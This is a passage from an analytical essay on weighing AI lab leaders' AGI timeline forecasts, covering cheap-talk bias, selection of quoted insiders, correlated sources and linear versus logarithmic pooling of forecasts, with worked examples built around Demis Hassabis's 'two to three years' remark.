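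The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly that point, when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's statement accurately summarized its central estimate, but it was also the most reassuring accurate summary available, even though many people suspect the company of exaggerating its progress.

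By November the incentives had become more mixed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's findings as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Cotra quotes the stock market filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can be sued over misleading filings, so this statement deserves more weight than one made in an interview. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, and some investors would have seen this one as a reason to buy.

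### How much a costless statement can convey

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker loses nothing by making and a listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and wants to push the listener's response in a certain direction. Because the listener knows about this bias, the speaker can convey only a rough category, and the categories get rougher as the bias grows.

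Their standard example can be adapted to AGI. Suppose an insider's honest estimate could be anything from 0 to 20 years, with every value equally likely, and the insider wants people to act as if AGI were half a year nearer than that. At best, listeners can learn which of four categories the estimate falls in: under 8 years, 8 to 14, 14 to 18, or 18 to 20. An insider with an estimate of 8 years, at the boundary, wants people to plan for 7.5. People who hear "under 8" plan for the middle of that category, 4 years, and people who hear "8 to 14" plan for 11. Both plans are 3.5 years from what the insider wants, so the insider has no reason to prefer either message. If listeners took a narrower early category at face value, insiders with somewhat later estimates would claim it too, and listeners could no longer rely on it.

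An insider with a two-year bias can credibly say only "under 14 years" or "over 14 years", and listeners learn nothing from an insider whose bias is five years or more.

The widest category is always at the early end, because the speaker is biased toward early dates. A listener who accepted this model and thought Hassabis wanted even slightly more urgency than his estimate justified would take "two to three years" to mean little more than "fairly soon." But the model overstates how much information is lost, because it assumes a single conversation that nobody ever checks, whereas people will remember in 2030 what Hassabis said in 2026.

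*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows how concern for reputation can lead forecasters to shift their forecasts toward the consensus. Suppose the public expects AGI in 2034, an insider's private evidence points to 2028, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 2031. Listeners who assume honesty can work out that the private evidence pointed to 2028, and when AGI arrives they will judge the insider by how close that evidence was. The insider expects AGI in 2031, so would rather appear to have had evidence for 2031, and can do so by forecasting mid-2032. Once listeners catch on, the bias disappears in the model, but forecasts become less precise.

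When only the best forecaster gets credit, forecasters instead exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, because a forecast that many others share earns little even if it is right. Lab leaders probably face some pressure to stay near the consensus and some to stand out from it. The public might well remember whoever predicted the right year for AGI, and an early date also gets attention immediately, while the consequences of being wrong come years later.

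Company earnings forecasts offer evidence of how managers behave when they have private knowledge and something to gain. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2005), Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken examined incentives to bias these forecasts, including the risk of lawsuits, managers' trades in their own company's shares, financial distress and competition in the industry. Managers were more willing to bias their forecasts in line with these incentives when earnings were hard to predict and the market could therefore less easily detect the bias. Investors seemed to allow for the predictable bias in good news but not in bad news.

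AGI dates are much harder to check than earnings. A company reports its earnings within months, in audited accounts with agreed definitions, while an AGI forecast may stay open for years and end in a dispute over what counts as AGI. If lab leaders behave like other managers, their motives can therefore affect their AGI forecasts more. The study doesn't give a number of years to add to those forecasts, because the direction of the bias depends on what each speaker stands to gain at the time.

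### Who joins and who gets quoted

Insiders could all be sincere and still give a misleading picture. Suppose 10% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and those researchers are nine times as likely as the others to join a frontier lab. They will then make up half the lab's staff. If journalists quote them four times as often as their colleagues, 80% of the quoted insiders will expect AGI within five years, compared with 10% of the field. This would happen even if nobody had learned anything from working at the lab.

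Selection of this kind explains early dates better than it explains narrowing. Hassabis gave all his recorded forecasts after co-founding DeepMind, so his reasons for entering the field can't explain the change from January to October. Selective reporting may explain part of it. Newspapers are more likely to report that a famous scientist thinks AGI is closer than he used to think than that he has repeated last year's range, so revisions are probably overrepresented in the published record.

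The best evidence on what employees think comes from a survey that Anthropic ran in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of its staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

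People at Anthropic evidently do expect fast progress, and the chief executive isn't just saying so for investors. Employees answering a questionnaire have much less reason to exaggerate, though they may own shares and they know who is asking. However, 91% is the share who said they expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, not the probability they gave it. If every employee thought such a discovery was 60% likely, nearly all of them might say yes.

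Anthropic staff and US adults had similar views of what AI could already do, and in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. According to the Korean summary, the researchers concluded that the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the labor market. The survey provides some support for this. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults. But selection would produce much the same gap in expectations, since people who already believed in rapid progress had more reason to apply to Anthropic.

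The survey's main findings don't distinguish between these explanations, because they include no date or range for AGI and nothing about what employees believed before they joined. A single survey also can't show whether anyone's range has narrowed. Asking the same employees each year for the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI would help, as would recording when they joined and whether they work with unreleased models. Selection would be the likelier explanation if new hires gave the same dates as people who had used those models for years, while private evidence would be likelier if employees changed their dates after gaining access.

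Questions about productivity are a poor substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff reported in October came from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

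### Signs that a narrower range carries information

An insider's forecast is a sign of private evidence only if the insider would have been less likely to make it without that evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that an insider has strong evidence of AGI within three years, and that an insider with such evidence would say "two to three years" 90% of the time. If motives would lead the insider to say so 60% of the time even without the evidence, hearing the remark raises the listener's estimate from 30% to only 39%. If an insider without the evidence would say so just 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 79%.

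An insider who has narrowed a range should be able to say which result caused the change, when it arrived and why it rules out some of the dates. In January, Hassabis said AGI needed one or two more big breakthroughs, so an interviewer could ask him which of them Google now has. General remarks about momentum are much weaker evidence, because an insider can make them in any good year. If the result is secret, the lab can show it to an outside evaluator, as Anthropic did with METR, and let the evaluator say whether it supports the forecast.

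Actions can also be evidence for a date, provided they would be a mistake if the date were wrong. Closing a promising research program because it wouldn't produce results until 2032 is much stronger evidence than buying more chips, which a lab with growing sales would do whether AGI was three years away or ten. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data even though he acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. This is good evidence that he takes the need for shared safety measures seriously, but it doesn't favor any particular year for AGI.

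Private and public statements should also agree. In Anthropic's risk report they differed slightly. The private version allowed for faster progress than the public one, which counts against the suspicion that the company was exaggerating its speed that summer. No such comparison exists for AGI dates. A lab's budget, hiring plans and chip orders for 2029 would show what its leaders expect more clearly than an interview does, but outsiders rarely see them. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which is one way to obtain such documents.

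Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, but that interest is easy to misjudge. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down and wanted mandatory safety rules. A slowdown and mandatory rules could both cost OpenAI money, but calling for them could also make its technology sound powerful, and rules may burden smaller rivals more. A clearer case would be a researcher who had built a career on the view that current methods can't reach AGI and then moved their predicted date earlier.

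At Davos, Hassabis moved his estimate for AGI later, even though an earlier date would have done more to attract recruits and create urgency. This one statement makes it harder to dismiss him as a promoter when he says that AGI is getting closer.

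## Combining insider intervals with other forecasts

Someone planning around AGI needs a probability, and an insider's interval is only one source for it. Expert panels, prediction platforms and published models also give dates, some decades later. To combine them, a forecaster corrects the insider's interval, estimates how many independent sources the insiders count as, restates the outside forecasts to refer to the same event, and averages the results with explicit weights. This section applies these steps to Hassabis's "two to three years" from October 2026 to estimate the chance of AGI, by his definition, by the end of 2029 and by the end of 2035.

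### From "two to three years" to a probability

If a forecaster reads the remark as an 80% interval and widens it 2.5 times, a factor near the middle of those from other fields, the interval becomes about 1.5 to 4.1 years, or April 2028 to November 2030. This calculation widens the interval on a log scale, which keeps the geometric midpoint at 2.45 years and raises the ratio of the upper bound to the lower from 1.5 to 1.5^2.5, or about 2.76. Dividing and multiplying the midpoint by √2.76 gives the new bounds.

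If the waiting time is lognormal, the widened interval implies a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. But it still implies nearly 100% by the end of 2035, because widening only allows for ordinary errors around the speaker's date. Hassabis's basic assumptions could also be wrong. For example, inventing deep hypotheses might require something that no lab yet knows how to build. To allow for this, the forecaster moves 20% of the probability to AGI arriving after 2035 or never. The 20% is the forecaster's judgment and doesn't come from a study.

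| Stage | 80% window | AGI by end of 2029 | AGI by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As spoken | October 2028 to October 2029 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Widened 2.5 times | April 2028 to November 2030 | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% moved to after 2035 or never | No upper end before 2036 | 60% | 80% |

The corrected forecast gives AGI a 56% chance by late October 2029. That is close to the even-odds reading on the record card, which fitted Hassabis's record best. Applying these corrections in full to the even-odds reading would discount the same remark twice.

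Widening doesn't move the center of the interval, and insiders' forecasts about coding have tended to be too early. Todd (2026) suggests in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 would have worked pretty well. It isn't clear how to extend this rule of thumb to forecasts of years. If the delay is at most 12 months whatever the horizon, "two to three years" becomes two to four. If the wait can be up to three times as long as forecast, it becomes two to nine. With the same 20% set aside, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is 54% in the first case and 25% in the second. The example keeps Hassabis's center, but a forecaster should also try a later one.

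### Why five insiders count as little more than one

Several lab leaders expect AGI within a few years, but their forecasts are not independent evidence. Insiders read the same results, use similar models and talk to one another, so if one is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same direction. If one insider's forecast doubles the odds of AGI by some date, from even to 2 to 1, five independent forecasts of the same strength would raise the odds to 32 to 1, or 97%, but five forecasts that are likely to share errors justify a smaller increase.

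Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. When *n* sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the effective number of sources is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the error variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* for the average of the *n* forecasts and σ²/*k* for an average of *k* independent forecasts. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number.

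With a correlation of 0.7, five insiders count as 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent insiders. In the example, they would raise the odds from even to about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%, compared with 67% for a single insider.

| Correlation between errors | Five insiders count as | Fifty insiders count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

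Nobody has measured how strongly insiders' errors about AGI dates correlate, so 0.7 is a guess. Forecasters whose errors correlate at ρ can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent forecasters, so at 0.7 even a whole company's staff would be worth less than one and a half. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much one more expert adds when that expert's errors correlate with the others'. At 0.7, a sixth insider adds less than 0.02 of an independent forecaster. One insider and one equally accurate outsider whose errors correlate at only 0.2 are together worth 1.7 independent forecasters, which is more than five insiders are worth.

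Such an outsider is hard to find. The AI Futures Project works outside the labs, but its August estimate of how fast AI was speeding up programmers used figures reported by lab employees. Kokotajlo also chose a doubling time of five months, although the figures suggested 3.6, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher he respects. In November the group relied heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. The prediction platform Metaculus now lists that November update among the key factors for its AGI question. A reader who consulted Anthropic, METR, the AI Futures Project and Metaculus would therefore see some of the same evidence four times.

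*Combining Overlapping Information* covers this kind of dependence, where experts' opinions overlap because they share information. When a forecaster can identify the shared evidence, the simplest remedy is to count it once. If the METR assessment has already changed the model-based forecast, an insider who cites it adds almost nothing.

### What outsiders expect

The slowest forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than an executive spends on an interview question. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical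 tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047 on the same assumption. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. A lognormal curve fitted to the earlier part of the experts' forecast gives about 2% by the end of 2029 and 13% by the end of 2035.

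Those figures are harder to use because the question asked panelists to forecast a future vote, and a majority might take years to accept that AGI had arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected to an earlier report on the same panel (LEAP) for presenting a forecast of panelists' votes as the probability of the event itself. The institute's team corrected the report's wording. The panel also answered before METR assessed Anthropic and before most of 2026's breakthroughs in mathematics.

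Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner. In October 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033, and the middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045. By early December 2026, the median had moved three years earlier, to April 15, 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. Some of that shift could reflect new participants, since an aggregate can move without any individual changing their mind, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* points out.

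A forecaster needs a spread as well as a median to get probabilities for 2029 and 2035. In October 2025 the median wait was about 2.6 times the lower quartile, and the upper quartile about 2.6 times the median, so a lognormal curve fits almost perfectly. Keeping the same proportions around the new median gives a 47% chance by the end of 2029 and 76% by the end of 2035.

Betting markets add less. In late 2025, The Information reported that bettors using real money on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. A company can announce AGI whenever it likes, as Brockman's launch briefing showed. On Manifold, which uses play money, traders gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2036. Early in 2025, according to *Forecasting AGI*, Manifold traders had given the same chance to AGI arriving before 2028. The two figures may come from markets with different criteria,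 and both are too old to include here.

The model-based forecasts from Lifland and colleagues are the earliest, giving a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. One of their methods extends Anthropic's graph of how much of its research work AI had automated, and gives late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Another, a toy model by Tom Davidson, gives a date in 2027 if AI can drive explosive progress through software alone. A forecaster has to guess how the 35–65% grows after 2027, and 75% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2035 seem reasonable.

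### Putting the forecasts on one event

The dates 2050, April 2030 and October 2029 refer to different events, so their average would not predict when any of them will happen. When Epoch AI, a research group, combined ten earlier forecasts, it warned that they defined advanced AI differently and that readers should treat the combined dates with extra caution. Wording alone can move a date by decades, as it did in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

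Metaculus is a good case for an adjustment because its AGI definition is harder to meet than Hassabis's in some ways and easier in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, notes that the Metaculus question requires general robotic abilities, in which AI lags. But the question doesn't require long independent projects or the new scientific insights that Hassabis's definition requires. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI in October.

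The forecaster can handle both differences by splitting the future into two cases. In one, a system has met the Metaculus criteria by the end of 2029, which has a 47% chance. Suppose there is then a 60% chance that some system also meets Hassabis's standard. In the other case, no system has met the Metaculus criteria. Suppose there is still a 10% chance that one meets Hassabis's standard and fails only on robotics. The total is

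0.47 × 60% + 0.53 × 10% = 34%.

For 2035, the same calculation with guesses of 85% and 20% lowers the estimate from 76% to 69%. The percentages are invented, but a reader who disagrees can see exactly what to change.

The institute's panel also uses a different milestone from Hassabis's. Its requirements for commercial release, a cost limit and a vote make its date later, while the lack of an Einstein standard makes it earlier. The example uses the panel's figures without adjustment, along with those of the AI Futures Project, whose milestone is probably at least as hard as Hassabis's. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the record card for Hassabis already excludes a long halt, so anyone who expects a halt should lower the combined result.

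| Forecast | Event | When made | By end of 2029 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, corrected | All human cognitive abilities, including new hypotheses | October 2026 | 60% | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beats strong professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost, and most panelists agree | April and May 2026 | 2% | 13% |
| Metaculus, adjusted | Hassabis's definition | December 2026 | 34% | 69% |
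| Lifland and colleagues, extended | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 75% | 90% |

Giving the three outside forecasts equal weight produces an average of 37% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2035.

### Two ways to pool

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If the insider gets a weight of 30% and the outside average gets 70%, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 37%, or 44%. Each weight can be read as the probability that a forecaster is well calibrated on this problem, which Epoch AI asked its staff to estimate. A 30% weight for Hassabis then means roughly a 30% chance that his corrected forecast is the one to use.

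A logarithmic pool instead averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. This gives extreme forecasts much more influence. If one source gives 50% and another gives 1%, an equally weighted linear pool gives 25.5%, while a logarithmic pool gives about 9%. If any source gives 0%, the logarithmic pool is also 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

| Insider weight | Linear, end of 2029 | Logarithmic, end of 2029 | Linear, end of 2035 | Logarithmic, end of 2035 |
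|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10%) | 39% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
| Middle (30%) | 44% | 34% | 64% | 66% |
| High (60%) | 51% | 45% | 71% | 73% |

The two methods nearly agree for 2035 but are about ten points apart for 2029. The gap comes almost entirely from the 2% attributed to the panel. If that were 1%, the middle logarithmic figure would fall from 34% to 30%, while the linear figure would barely change. The panel never stated the 2%, which comes from extrapolating a curve to well before its earliest published date, 2039. The logarithmic pool depends too heavily on that extrapolation to be a good choice here, so the linear pool is safer. The linear pool also preserves the disagreement between the forecasts by keeping substantial probability on both early and late dates.

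Epoch AI's review also found that the combined date from its model-based forecasts was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. Those forecasts had medians ranging from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. The method matters less when forecasts are close together. Atkinson fitted smooth curves to the individual forecasts of Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, and combined them with a logarithmic pool, taking the geometric mean of the odds. The result, an even chance of AGI by 2043, was similar to the team's own.

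### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case, with a linear pool, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | By end of 2029 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside forecast | Panel alone to models alone | 19% to 70% | 33% to 87% |
| Insider weight | 10% to 60% | 39% to 51% | 60% to 71% |
| Probability moved to after 2035 | 50% to none | 37% to 48% | 55% to 70% |
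| Center of the insider's interval | Wait multiplied under Todd's rule, to unchanged | 33% to 44% | 62% to 64% |
| Pooling method | Logarithmic to linear | 34% to 44% | 66% to 64% |
| Widening factor | 5 to no widening | 41% to 49% | 63% to 64% |

The choice of outside forecast affects the result far more than the weight given to the insider. Switching from the panel to the models raises the 2029 figure by about 50 points, while raising the insider's weight from 10% to 60% adds only 12. Hassabis's corrected forecast lies between the panel's and the models', so it can't move the average very far. Working out why the panel and the models disagree is therefore a better first use of limited time than deciding whether Hassabis deserves 30% or 40%.

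That advice changes for someone who combines the insider's forecast with only the panel's. Raising the insider's weight from 10% to 60% would then move the 2029 figure from 8% to 37%, so the main difficulty would be deciding how much to trust insiders.

### The case for near-full deference, and for almost none

The argument for following insiders closely rests on their access and recent track record. 80,000 Hours thinks company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated progress over the past 18 months the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Even Todd, whose own forecasts were bolder than most, expected in August 2025 that AI would solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics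 problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. If careful outsiders keep making errors like that, their longer ranges may simply reflect a less current and less accurate picture of AI.

A forecaster convinced by this might give the corrected insider forecast 90% of the weight, which produces a 58% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and 78% by the end of 2035. Those figures are still far below the 95% and near-certainty in the uncorrected remark. The results Todd scored mostly concern the next year or two and tasks with clear answers, so they don't justify dropping the corrections from a forecast about original science.

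Others would ignore insiders almost completely. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that company leaders' job is to overhype, and compared them to cryptocurrency executives forecasting cryptocurrency's future and tobacco executives vouching for tobacco's safety. The commenter preferred to rely on experts and forecasters outside the companies. Company leaders do have an incentive to overhype, but that doesn't show that AGI is far away, and the outside experts and forecasters have also made large errors.

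Double counting is a better reason for a very low weight. Metaculus forecasters read the news, so their median presumably already reflects what Hassabis and other insiders have said. Without a separate weight for Hassabis, the example gives 37% and 57%. But the models also rely on evidence from inside Anthropic, so a forecaster who wants to exclude insiders would also need to drop the models. The panel and Metaculus alone give 18% and 41%, though even these reflect what their forecasters learned from company announcements.

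A moderate weight of about 30% on the insider's interval seems a reasonable starting point, mainly because insiders see results early but much of what they see reaches outsiders within months. The weight should be higher for an insider who gives percentiles, does well on test questions with horizons of a year or more, and lets an outside evaluator examine the reason for a change in the forecast. It should be lower for one who changes the definition of AGI or cites only public results.

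In a linear pool, the forecaster can also use events to update the insider's weight. Suppose the insider's view implied a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 specialists would credit an AI with an important hypothesis no person had suggested, while the outside forecasts implied 30%. If this happens, the forecaster doubles the odds on the insider's view from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises its weight from 30% to 46%. If it doesn't, the forecaster multiplies the original odds by 0.4/0.7, which lowers the weight to about 20%.

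The event has to bear on the actual disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But it pointed out that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks measure progress toward it poorly. A panelist whose late date depended on slow benchmark progress has lost a good deal of credibility in 2026, much more than one who always expected high scores and a long wait for original science.

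### When the insider narrows the range again

Suppose that in April 2027 Hassabis says AGI is "a year and a half to two years" away and gives no new reason. His new window runs from October 2028 to April 2029, so he has cut six months from the late end. A forecaster who widens this window by a factor of 2.5 gets July 2028 to October 2029. The late end of the corrected interval was previously November 2030, so it has moved 13 months earlier because the forecaster applied a fixed factor to a range that Hassabis had narrowed without explanation.

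The forecaster should instead keep the October forecast and update it only for the six months that have passed without AGI, which hardly changes it. Keeping the late end at November 2030 would require widening the interval in the April remark about fivefold. If the forecaster suspects that Hassabis has evidence he can't disclose, moving part of the way toward the April interval is reasonable. An interviewer could help by asking about obstacles he has already named. According to 澎湃新闻, he said in April 2026 that computing power was the biggest bottleneck, so the interviewer could ask whether Google now has more than he expected then.

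When Hassabis cites new evidence, the forecaster should check whether the other inputs already reflect it. If METR publishes a surprising result, the Metaculus forecast, the models' forecasts and Hassabis's own may all shift within a month. A forecaster who updates the outside average for the result, then updates again because Hassabis changed his mind, would count the result twice.

A forecaster who expects the next insider remark to give an earlier date should already have adjusted their forecast for it, so the remark should change very little when it comes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* applies this reasoning to its author's own forecast. The run of earlier dates in early 2026 suggested that later revisions would go the same way, so the author updated immediately.

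The weights also need updating when forecast dates pass without AGI. The corrected insider forecast gives a 44% chance that October 2029 will end without AGI, and the outside average gives about 65%. If that happens, the insider's weight falls from 30% to 23%. A forecaster who had used the uncorrected 80% interval, which left only 10% for later dates, would have to cut the weight to about 6%. Correcting the interval also means that the insider gains less weight if the forecast comes true.

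### When to plan for the early date

A median date is often the wrong basis for a decision. 80,000 Hours compares the disagreement over AGI to a case where 30% of experts say an airplane will explode and 70% say it won't. The lack of consensus is no reason to board the plane.

The threshold for acting depends on costs. Suppose a hospital network can spend $1 million now on securing its systems and avoid a $10 million loss if AGI arrives by the end of 2029. On average, the spending pays for itself if the chance of that exceeds 10%. The middle case gives 44%, and combining the panel with a 30% insider weight still gives 19%. Only a weighting of 90% for the panel and 10% for Hassabis falls below the threshold, at 8%. The network can therefore spend the money without settling most of the arguments about weights.

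The early dates matter even more when preparations take a long time. If the work takes two years and starts in December 2026, the corrected insider forecast gives a 31% chance that AGI will arrive before the work is finished. Waiting a year for better evidence raises that chance to 60%. A planner who waited until AGI seemed more likely than not would probably start too late.

Other decisions need protection against AGI arriving late instead. A city that closed its nursing school because it expected AGI by 2030 could face years of staff shortages if AGI took longer, and in the middle case there is a 36% chance that AGI won't exist by the end of 2035. The city could reasonably pay for early safeguards against AI while keeping the school open.
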